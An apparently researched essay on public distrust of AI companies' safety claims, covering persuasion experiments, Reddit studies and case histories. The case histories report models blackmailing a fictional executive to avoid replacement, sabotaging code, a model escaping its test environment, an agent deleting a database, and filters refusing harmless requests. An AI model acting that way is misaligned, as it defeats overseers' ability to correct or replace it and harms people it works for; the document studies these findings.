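These results do not show that people ignore the source of a claim. A scientist, a journalist and an unnamed AI model have no obvious stake in a reader's view of energy use or public policy, while Sam Altman has a very large stake in what people think of AI.

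Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the only recent test of warnings from AI company heads, in which focus groups rated messages as they heard them. In July 2026, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced the three men's warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This worked much better, and people stopped treating the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

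This was not an experiment, because Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two versions and changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including an argument about AI making people dumber. It also doesn't say how many people took part. The result still makes sense, because a listener who suspects Altman's motives can discount his prediction more easily than a break-in at another company, which had no reason to help OpenAI advertise. The groups also supported specific safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaigner may not need to persuade people that Altman is sincere.

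### Telling people about a motive

Another approach is to keep the speaker the same and tell the audience that the speaker may have a motive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models make honest mistakes but can also have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and may present evidence selectively. The warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 48%, or about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

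In the second of the two studies, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no significant difference. The warnings also did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI overall, so participants seem to have become more guarded in that conversation but not toward the technology in general.

The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the motive described in its warning was not financial. The warning also mentioned honest mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from mentioning motives. But if the result carries over to companies, a reminder that a developer profits from its claims could make those claims considerably less persuasive. That would be useful against false claims, but it would do harm by making people doubt true ones as well. Orchinik and Rand therefore call for research on making people more discerning, not just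 more sceptical.

There is little evidence that independent checks raise public trust in AI, though they are the obvious way to help people tell which safety claims to believe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that people are more likely to trust an outside reviewer's findings, and cites a 2012 study that predates frontier developers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) makes a case for independent certification but doesn't test it. Surveys show that people want outside experts to test AI, but those people may not believe the results. Someone who thinks the whole industry is corrupt may think an auditor it pays is corrupt too. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing people identical test results with and without an auditor's name.

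### Does safety talk hurt the speaker?

Some commentators think AI companies damage themselves by discussing safety at all. In a Fortune article, *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that Amodei's constant talk of safety implies that the whole industry is unsafe. She says airlines learned to avoid this. By the 1930s, their advertisements didn't show mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make a passenger think of a crash. Amodei blames the public's low opinion of AI on the industry not delivering enough of its promised benefits, not on his warnings.

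Gioino's historical evidence shows what airlines believed about advertising, but not whether they were right. She also describes Pan Am's campaign in the 1980s to reassure passengers about security, and the bomb that destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 and killed 270 people. The bombing would have hurt Pan Am even without the advertisements. Pan Am was also giving assurances of safety, which look dishonest after a disaster, whereas much of what Amodei says is a warning about risk, which can look honest after one.

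No experiment seems to have tested the claim directly, though some have tested how warnings affect trust in a product. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people saw one of several structured warnings about using chatbots for health information, and 116 saw none. Those who saw a warning trusted the chatbots less, by a little under half a standard deviation, but were about as confident as those who saw none in deciding when to rely on one. Brodeur and colleagues found that bad news about AI's energy use made people say they would use AI less, though it didn't significantly change their preferences among household appliances.

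These results support half of Gioino's argument and count against the theory that fear makes ordinary customers more likely to buy AI. But they don't measure trust in the company. A patient who hears about a drug's side effects may trust the drug less but the doctor more. Similarly, Amodei could lose some sales by warning people about AI and still be more widely believed.

### Correcting conspiracy beliefs with a chatbot

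The most promising method in recent research for correcting a false suspicion is a conversation with a chatbot. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that such conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average. Participants described a theory they found convincing, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model that argued against it, and rated their confidence again. The change was surprisingly large, since corrections of conspiracy theories usually have modest effects that shrink or vanish among committed believers.

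In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026, *Just the Facts*) removed one possible cause at a time to find out why conversations with an AI change people's beliefs. The effect persisted when they told the AI to inform instead of persuade, halved the length of its replies, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or evidence. They conclude that relevant counterevidence accounts for most of the effect, and that a person who could supply as much of it might do about as well.

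In one version, participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and the conversations still worked. This looks inconsistent with Orchinik and Rand's finding that a warning halves persuasion. Only 132 people were in this group, but the researchers had planned groups of roughly that size to have a good chance of detecting a halving. They could easily have missed a smaller loss, such as a quarter. A more likely explanation than the small sample, which Orchinik and Rand raise, is that warnings matter less for factual beliefs than for political attitudes, where both sides usually have reasonable arguments.

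Most of the theories in the original research were old, with plenty of published evidence against them. Suspicions about AI companies often follow a recent incident that few people understand yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot conversations about recent events, within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. On a 100-point scale, these conversations lowered participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points more than conversations on unrelated topics did, and by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts did.

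The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the attempt on Trump, people who had discussed it with the chatbot were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt. People who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious than others about a church shooting a few weeks later, but they scored slightly lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

Little was known about Trump's attacker, so the chatbot relied less on facts than it does with old conspiracy theories, and more on advising caution until there was more evidence. That advice would have been equally sensible if there had been a plot, so a fall in belief at that stage doesn't show that people's views became more accurate.

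### Models can argue for a plot too

The same method can also make people believe in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four experiments to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for the theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions and promoted conspiracies just as readily.

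People liked the chatbot better when it argued for the conspiracy theory. They thought its arguments were stronger and that it gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. The theories were overwhelmingly false. In one conversation, the chatbot gave made-up evidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and the participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%. A second conversation correcting the false claims lowered it to 10%.

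That participant was an extreme case, but corrections generally worked. In the first experiment, they left people about 6 points less convinced than at the start. Large shifts of at least 40 points were also more common among people who heard arguments against a theory (16%) than among those who heard arguments in favour (7%). One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

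Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, and arguments against the theories worked nearly as well as before. The model's claims were now mostly, though not entirely, accurate, but they still moved people towards theories that were mostly false. A company's chatbot could similarly mislead people about the company by choosing which true facts to mention.

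### When the chatbot's maker is the accused

None of these experiments tested what happens when a chatbot defends the company that made it. In the research on assassinations, for example, OpenAI had no particular interest in whether people blamed a lone gunman. If someone accuses OpenAI of hiding its models' dangers and ChatGPT replies that there is no good evidence for it, people could reasonably discount the reply, even though it might be true, because OpenAI built ChatGPT and can change what it says.

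*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) comes closest to testing this situation. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken economic belief, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT. Some first read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Altman with a politician from the opposing party, either Trump or Nancy Pelosi. It reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Without any message, 34% of people abandoned the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22% after the strongest message. People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more with the chatbot rather than ignoring it.

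So the corrections kept most of their effect even after an attack on the AI's maker. Such an attack could weaken them more when the AI is correcting a charge against the AI industry, because Altman's company has an interest in denying that it is hiding something, while his political friends have little to do with whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Orchinik and Rand also cite earlier findings that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking to it, and many people who suspect AI companies of a plot presumably distrust AI.

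How well a correction works would probably also depend on the accusation. Someone who thinks that laboratories and donors invented the risk of extinction is mistaken about public facts, which she can check without trusting the chatbot's maker. An accusation that the company is hiding something is harder to answer, because the decisive evidence would be in its private files. A chatbot that hasn't seen those files can't supply the kind of facts that produced most of the effect in the other conversations. Even if it had seen them, the user would still need someone outside the company to confirm its account.

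## Online discussion: how communities read AI safety messages

Unlike surveys and experiments, online forums show what people say about AI unprompted, but the people who post are not a representative sample of the public. Reddit's users, for example, are younger, more educated and more often male than the public as a whole. Forums are also where people respond most quickly to a company's safety claims, and many of them accuse the company of hype or concealment.

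### Trust and distrust on Reddit

Pessianzadeh and colleagues collected about 230,000 posts on generative AI from 39 Reddit communities, posted between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2025. They recruited people online to label 2,690 of the posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. Five people labeled each post, and the researchers kept it only if at least three chose the same label. This left 2,227 posts. Exactly three people agreed on the label for 39% of these, and all five agreed for 25%.

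To measure agreement they used Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the fact that people choosing labels at random would sometimes match:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is how often two readers of the same post agreed, on average, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.42, which means agreement was 42% of the way from chance to perfect. Researchers usually call this moderate agreement. The figure probably overstates how consistently readers labeled the posts, because posts with no majority label seem to have been excluded before the calculation.

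The researchers then tested several language models on posts that people had labelled, and used GPT-5.1 to label the full collection. In the test, GPT-5.1 found 91% of the posts labelled as distrust and 80% of those labelled as trust, but only 15% of those labelled as both, so the results miss most posts that express mixed feelings.

In the full collection, 31% of posts expressed trust, 26% distrust, 41% neither and 1% both. Trust stayed slightly more common than distrust over the period, and distrust rose and fell without a steady upward trend. But it is doubtful that trust was more common, because among the posts that people labelled, 44% expressed distrust and 36% trust. The model's mistakes don't explain the difference, since in the test it slightly overcounted distrust and undercounted trust. The labelled sample may have been less representative than the researchers intended, or dropping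 the disputed posts may have changed the proportions. It seems safest to treat trust and distrust as roughly equally common.

In every category, most posts were based on personal experience with AI. Only a minority were based mainly on opinions of the companies, more often in distrust posts than in trust posts. In one post labelled as distrust, the writer complains that GPT-4 has stopped following simple instructions. Nearly nine in ten distrust posts involved unreliability, while about one in six involved a belief that the AI had harmful intentions. The label for deception also covers chatbots that make up facts, so a post can have that label even if the writer doesn't suspect a company of lying.

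The study therefore mostly measures trust in a tool. A programmer who relies on ChatGPT every day may not believe anything Sam Altman says about extinction, but her posts about ChatGPT would still count as trust. An earlier study of social media comments, *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023), separated comments by topic and found that those on OpenAI and the AI industry were more often negative than positive, although comments on AI as a whole leaned positive. Opinion polls show the same gap between attitudes toward products and attitudes toward their makers.

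### Is conspiracy framing becoming more common?

No published research appears to track how often people describe AI risk, or those who warn of it, as part of a secret plan. The closest study, *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), examines complaints. It used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 about harm from AI. A steadily growing share of these were about "misleading AI capabilities and vendor hype".

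In many of the posts, employees complain that managers have believed the marketing and ordered them to use AI that can't do the job. They accuse companies of hyping AI's usefulness, not its danger. Someone who has to correct a chatbot's mistakes at work may well doubt that it could end civilisation, but the trend doesn't show how many people make that connection.

The method would also miss most suspicion about safety claims. The researchers excluded general complaints about corporate policies, as well as hypothetical harms unless the writer was clearly distressed by them. They also left out comments, where people usually respond to announcements. Posts about the concentration of power, a likely subject for conspiracy theories, were too rare to get their own category. Most of the researchers work at Google, but that probably doesn't explain the rise in complaints about hype, since the result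 is unflattering to AI companies.

A better study would follow the same forums every month and sample the comments under each new safety claim. Researchers would record whether each comment alleges lying, secrecy or coordination, and report the share that do rather than the total, because the total will grow whenever AI is in the news. They would also need to check their labels carefully, because if five people often can't agree on whether a post about ChatGPT expresses trust, they will probably also disagree about sarcastic comments on Anthropic.

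### How communities differ

No study seems to have compared how several communities react to the same safety claim, so the differences have to be inferred from studies of other questions.

Some communities are hostile to AI because of what it does to their members' work. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) looked at comments suggesting that a posted image was made by AI. In early 2023, 39% of these comments were negative in art communities that banned AI images, compared with about 28% in communities without a ban. By the end of the year, the share had risen in both groups and was higher in the communities without a ban. The bans may have kept more AI images out, or the communities without bans may have become less tolerant. An artist who thinks AI companies took her work without asking has a reason to doubt their talk of responsibility,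 but she can't infer from it whether they overstate or understate the danger.

Other critics of AI fear it. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about AI's dangers and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. About 12% of the posts they sorted by theme concerned AI escaping control or threatening human survival, and 15% concerned addiction and dependency. Fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk. People who write such posts probably don't think companies invented the danger, though they may well think companies hide it.

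Enthusiasts often experience "safety" as an obstacle. Rowe and colleagues found a category of complaints about filters that block harmless requests, including creative writing. A user whose novel keeps setting off a filter may come to see safety as an excuse for control. The company has a motive to issue risk warnings, but this user also has a motive to call them hype, since they may delay the next model or restrict who can use it.

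Programmers seem fairly positive about AI tools. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) found that stories about AI projects on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, received more positive than negative feedback, though the general attitude was neutral. Programmers' doubts are often about what AI can do. One AI professional interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) called the idea of AI as a coworker "more a marketing ploy" than a reasonable claim. Programmers see AI make mistakes every day, but they can draw opposite conclusions from the same mistake. When a coding agent deletes a company's database, one programmer may conclude that AI is ordinary, unreliable software, and another that people will give unreliable software dangerous powers.

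Most writers on the forums AI safety researchers use, such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, already accept that advanced AI could be dangerous, so they direct their suspicion at companies' assurances. They use "safetywashing" to mean work that makes a company look careful without making its systems much safer. These readers can spot a weak safety plan that a newspaper reporter would miss, but they may be too quick to accept a warning that fits their views.

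Much of the criticism of AI risk treats the people who warn about it as mistaken rather than dishonest. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers said about AI risk into chains of reasoning. One speaker argued that talk of doom resembles a new religion, another that it comes from men's anxiety about their status, and two that fiction has taught people to fear AI. These numbers are far too small to show how common each argument is.

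### Two discussions read closely

A close reading can show how people reason about a safety claim, but not how many reason that way. The two examples here are a long thread among programmers in 2026 and a blog post about a YouTube video. Both came up in a search for arguments that AI risk is hype, so they probably contain more accusations than most discussions. Contentious subjects also attract more comments, as *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) found for online videos.

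The thread began with a news article about critics who say that fear of AI benefits AI companies. Much of the argument was about Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model because the model was good at finding security flaws. The table sorts five of the claims by whether they involve knowing deception, secrecy and coordination, and by what evidence the commenter said would count.

| Claim | Knowing deception | Secrecy | Coordination | Evidence the commenter would accept |
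|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives don't believe their own warnings, which are marketing for investors | Yes | Their real beliefs | Not specified | None named |
| Altman promised computing power for safety research to please worried staff, and never meant to provide it | Yes | His intentions | None | None named |
| Anthropic's announcement about Mythos was a publicity stunt | Yes | The model's real abilities | Within one company | Silence while Anthropic made the model safe |
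| Companies will get friends in government to shut off open models when the time is right | Yes | A plan | Companies and officials | None named |
| Amodei is wrong that human-level AI is about three years away | No | None | None | Its arrival by then |

The claim about open models comes closest to a full conspiracy theory, because it requires a hidden plan involving both companies and officials. The claim about Amodei's forecast is an ordinary disagreement that can be checked when the forecast's deadline arrives. The claim about Altman falls between these two. Anyone can check whether OpenAI provided the promised computing power, but a broken promise wouldn't prove that he never intended to keep it.

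A less obvious flaw in the argument about Mythos is that the commenter could not have seen the only evidence he would accept. He said that if the model were really dangerous, Anthropic would have kept quiet and worked on making it safe. But then he would never have heard of the model, and could not have credited the company for its silence. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had a practical reason to speak, because it couldn't fix so many security flaws without help from other organisations.

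Elsewhere in the thread, someone wrote that AI companies that don't openly report their systems' mistakes are dishonest, whereas another commenter had treated such openness as a publicity stunt. Neither commenter seems to have been inconsistent. Different people want different things, but company staff who read the thread as the voice of "the public" could easily conclude that the public is impossible to satisfy.

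The most productive exchange was about a claim that people could test whatever they thought of Anthropic's motives. An Anthropic researcher had told a conference that a simple prompt was enough to make an AI model find unknown security flaws. One commenter thought this was nonsense, or a demonstration on a rigged program, and pointed out that Anthropic's own report on Mythos described a much more elaborate method. Another replied that he and many others had reproduced the result, and gave the prompt, which directs the model to one file at a time. Part of the dispute had been about whether "a simple prompt" meant one request for each file or one for a whole program. The result concerned models already on sale, though, so it doesn't show that Mythos was dangerous enough to withhold.

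Some defenders of the companies reasoned no better than the accusers. They said people call AI risk a marketing stunt because the truth frightens them. This may be true of some people, but someone who attributes every objection to fear has no reason to consider any objection on its merits.

The blog post attacks a popular science presenter for a video about the dangers of AI, which, according to the blogger, a campaign group paid for. The blogger sees the campaign as part of a strategy by AI companies to eliminate open models through regulation, but decides that the presenter probably doesn't know this and just hasn't researched the subject. Keeley objected that conspiracy theories require more and more liars as they grow. The blogger avoids this problem by treating the presenter as a dupe. A theory can include any number of dupes without becoming obviously absurd, because nobody has to recruit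 them or keep them quiet. But each dupe still has to be wrong about AI, and the blogger would have to show that by discussing AI itself.

The presenter was right that Nobel Prize winners signed the 2023 extinction statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it, and both won Nobel Prizes in 2024. The blogger wrongly says that the laureates signed a different document. His mistake doesn't refute his suspicion about lobbying, but it removes one of his reasons for thinking that the video misled people.

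### How suspicion becomes immune to evidence

Suppose a company's new model does badly in a safety test. A suspicious observer calls the company reckless if it releases the model, and calls it marketing if the company holds the model back. He says the company is advertising the model's power if it publishes the test results, and covering up if it doesn't. Any one of these judgements could be right, but if he would criticise the company whatever it did, his low opinion of it doesn't depend on its actions.

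People can reach this position by steps that each seem sensible. They first discount what a company says because it has something to gain. Then they ask what it gains from each thing it does, and they can always find an answer. A release brings revenue, restraint brings publicity, disclosure brings a reputation for honesty, and silence avoids blame. Next they assume that the gain was the purpose. After that, nothing the company does can convince them of its good faith, and they dismiss outside confirmation too. They say that an auditor who confirms the company's account is paid by the company, and that an unpaid academic who confirms it wants grants or has been fooled.

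Probability theory shows what is wrong with this. Let $H$ be the suspicion that the company is deceiving the public, and let $D$ be the event that it discloses its test results. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid D)\,P(D) + P(H \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)$$

The observer's current confidence in $H$ must equal the average of his confidence after disclosure and after silence, weighted by how likely he thinks each is, so it can't rise in both cases. Suppose he is 60% confident and thinks disclosure and silence are equally likely. If silence would raise his confidence to 80%, disclosure must lower it to 40%. Someone who expects to become more suspicious whatever happens should either be more suspicious already or admit that neither outcome is evidence about $H$.

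This rule allows some pairs of complaints that sound inconsistent. Recklessness and exaggeration are different faults, so a release can be evidence of the first and restraint can be evidence of the second. A company that discloses a far worse accident than anyone expected may also reasonably lose trust, even though disclosing it was better than hiding it. The mistake is to merge all the charges into a single belief that the company is bad, and then treat every event as evidence for that belief.

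The best way to test the suspicion is to decide in advance what evidence would count against it, and to choose evidence the company doesn't control. If the charge is that a company invents dangers, researchers who don't depend on it for money or access could repeat its tests. If the charge is that holding back a model is marketing, a release with no new safeguards once the publicity has died down would support it, while a long and expensive delay would count against it.

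Private documents released through a lawsuit would be even better evidence. Messages in which executives laughed at their own warnings would prove the strict charge of hype. If the executives instead expressed the same worries in private as in public, anyone who still believed the charge would have to suppose that they were pretending to each other.

### Distrust as a summary of experience

A person who distrusts an AI company may reply that she is remembering how it behaved before, not being closed-minded. Someone who has watched a company break several promises doesn't have to ignore them when judging the next one. People treat unreliable builders and politicians the same way, which saves time. Her distrust may look immune to evidence only because most new evidence is weak compared with what she already has.

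Her opinion, by contrast, still responds to evidence. Suppose she is 90% sure the company's concern for safety is insincere. The company then gives up a large amount of revenue to delay a risky model. She thinks it is four times as likely to do this if its concern is sincere as if it isn't. Her odds that the concern is insincere should then fall from 9:1 to 9:4, or from 90% to about 69%. She still distrusts the company, so an observer who sees only her distrust might think the delay had no effect. A second, independent sacrifice that was equally convincing would lower her estimate to 36%.

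A company that has broken safety promises has shown that it will accept more danger than it said it would. That is a good reason to doubt its next assurance, and some reason to suspect it would play down a danger that got in the way of a product. It is much weaker evidence that the company makes dangers up. A commenter who cites a broken safety promise to show that AI risk is hype has good reason to distrust the company but draws the wrong conclusion, since a company that neglects safety is more worrying if the danger is real.

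## Case histories: warnings and findings dismissed as hype, and what later checks showed

Outsiders can often check within a few months or years whether a danger is as large as a company says. They tried to, with varying success, after five well-known announcements and incidents between 2019 and 2026, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic.

### GPT-2 and the model too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text, sometimes plausibly for a page or more. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but OpenAI published only a version with less than a tenth as many. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam or phishing. OpenAI called its decision to withhold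 the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the signatories of the announcement.

Academics who worked on language models were mostly scornful. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaint that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get media attention. The blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) mocked a puffy press release that came with an animation of dancing text. Yann LeCun joked that every new human can spread fake news too, and asked whether we should stop making babies. The digital-rights group EFF thought the subject important but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

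The most specific complaint was that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, while Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted by The Next Web, knew of no outside researcher who had seen the large model. Half of the email to journalists was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general, and many headlines merged the two into a story about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI's staff later said they had meant that they couldn't be sure GPT-2 was safe, not that they knew it was dangerous. OpenAI also stood to gain from the attention, since it set up a for-profit arm the next month and took a billion dollars from Microsoft in July.

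Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind GPT-2, thought his colleagues were missing the point, because people outside the field were stunned by what the model could do. But he also calculated that anyone could build a copy for about $100,000, which a foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily pay. Withholding the model would therefore allow a few months to prepare, but would also keep it from small organisations that needed it to develop defences. He concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

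He was right about the copies. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who published one of the copies, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model did more to slow work on countermeasures than to stop replication.

Outside researchers with access to the full GPT-2 model found that some of the feared misuses were feasible. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers thought GPT-2's news articles were credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause.

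Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI monitored forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, from people who showed little technical understanding, but no actual misuse. They attributed the talk, which had declined by mid-May, to media coverage of the launch, so the warning may itself have caused much of the interest in misuse. In November, OpenAI released the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

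OpenAI could only watch public forums for misuse, and it admitted that a government or a sophisticated criminal group could have used GPT-2 without being noticed. Some possible misuse later turned up in scientific journals. In *Tortured phrases* (2021), Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov described published papers with bizarre substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. They ran a GPT-2 detector on the abstracts of recent papers, and the ones it flagged were concentrated in a single journal. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Bad translations signal misconduct in scientific articles*, they later screened 140,000 abstracts and found hundreds of suspect papers, and the journal's publisher retracted or removed 165 articles.

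This is weak evidence that anyone used GPT-2 to write them. If the detector wrongly flags one human-written abstract in 200, it will flag 700 out of 140,000 even if people wrote them all. A constant error rate wouldn't explain why the flagged abstracts were concentrated in one journal, but machine translation might. When Cabanac and colleagues ran some French texts through a translation program, the detector clearly marked the results as fake. The publisher acted because of poor peer review and heavily paraphrased content, and the researchers claimed no definitive proof.

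The better evidence of misuse concerns GPT-3, a more capable model that OpenAI opened to outside developers in 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3. These people had many purposes besides the political disinformation that OpenAI had prepared for, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

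The critics were largely right about GPT-2. It did little visible harm, withholding it didn't stop others from building it, and OpenAI handled the press badly. The critics were less right about the general worry, since people did misuse the next model, though often not in the ways OpenAI expected. Little evidence supports the strict charge of hype, that OpenAI knew GPT-2 was harmless, because OpenAI had said from the start that it wasn't sure. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was probably about right in 2019 when he applauded OpenAI's intentions but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted.

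### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test, and then published a longer study of 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, as Anthropic describes it, a model works as an email agent for a fictional firm, with instructions to serve American interests. The emails show that the firm is adopting a more global outlook and will replace the model that day with one that shares the new goals. They also show that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to blackmail him, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96 of 100 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80.

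Critics objected that the researchers' test design had largely determined the result. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* makes this argument about Anthropic's first version of the test, in which the model blackmailed in 84% of runs. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and the story left it almost no other way to pursue them. On this view, the model was a text-continuation program that had simply continued a thriller. A LessWrong forum discussion, *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the study's authors, saying he had gone through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude.

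The researchers did not deny that the scenario was contrived, and they explained in their report how they had closed off the model's alternatives. They wrote the scenario to imply that other employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that anyone who might succeed Kyle agreed with him. They left the model one bad option so that they could measure how often it misbehaved and compare that rate across companies. With many options, a model can misbehave in many ways, which are hard to count. They also said that real deployments usually offer more alternatives than failure or harm (Fortune, 2025).

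The results don't support the claim that the set-up forced the models to blackmail. If it had, all of them would have done it, but with the same prompt GPT-4o did so in 15% of runs, Alibaba's Qwen3 in 9%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none, though a small addition to the prompt raised Maverick's rate to 12%. None of the models misbehaved in a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals. The prompts that Lynch had tuned on Claude also worked on most other companies' models, so the behavior wasn't a quirk of one system. Anthropic also had Claude judge, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real, the opposite of what one would expect from a model only playing along with a story.

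The critics are right, however, that the 96% figure is almost no help in estimating how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often a model faces a dilemma like this one. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens in one session out of ten million. If people ran 100 million sessions a day, a model that blackmails in 96% of such cases would attempt it nearly ten times a day. Nobody knows the real frequency, and Anthropic said in its report that it wasn't aware of any case outside tests.

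Anthropic published its code, so other people could check the result. At least one outside experimenter tried variants of the scenario and concluded that such behaviour was more common, and needed less extreme prompting, than Anthropic's description suggested. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends tests of this kind but calls for a measure of how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own initiative. Such a measure seems to be the most useful thing still missing, because it would let researchers compare an artificial scenario with the instructions that businesses really give.

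*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in newer models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. One of its authors works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, but others work at Anthropic, so the paper is not an independent check. Anthropic has reported that further training makes its models misbehave less in scenarios like these.

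Anyone who told the public that AI systems were already blackmailing people to stay alive can fairly be accused of hype. The charge is weak against the study itself, because the researchers described the limits of the scenario and their central finding, that many models will resort to such blackmail when given the chance, held for models from rival companies. Those companies had strong reason to dispute the result if they could.

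### Espionage that nobody else could see

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign run largely by its own model. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its coding tool, against about thirty targets. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*, the targets included large technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions reached sensitive systems. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

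US senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation of AI. LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* explains that LeCun thought companies such as Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would shut out open models. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Meta had released open models, so he had an interest in the matter too.

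IBTimes says LeCun disputed that a Chinese group had carried out the attacks, but it quotes him only on Anthropic's motives, not on the accuracy of its report. The attack is an odd argument against open models, since the spies used a closed one. A supporter of restrictions could answer that Anthropic caught them only because it could see what its customers were doing, and that nobody would see a spy running an open model on his own computers.

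Security researchers had a better objection, which was that Anthropic's report left out technical details. Companies that report a cyberattack usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or characteristic files that other organisations can look for in their own networks. The Stack quotes an information security consultant who complained that Anthropic had published none and had given no hint of how it knew who the attackers were. He called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Unlike LeCun's accusation, this complaint doesn't depend on guessing at motives, and Anthropic could have answered it by publishing more.

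Anthropic may have had decent reasons to withhold details of the attack. It had notified some of the victims and was working with the authorities, and publishing details can expose victims or help other attackers. But a company that had exaggerated would give the same reasons, so they don't help outsiders decide whether Anthropic exaggerated.

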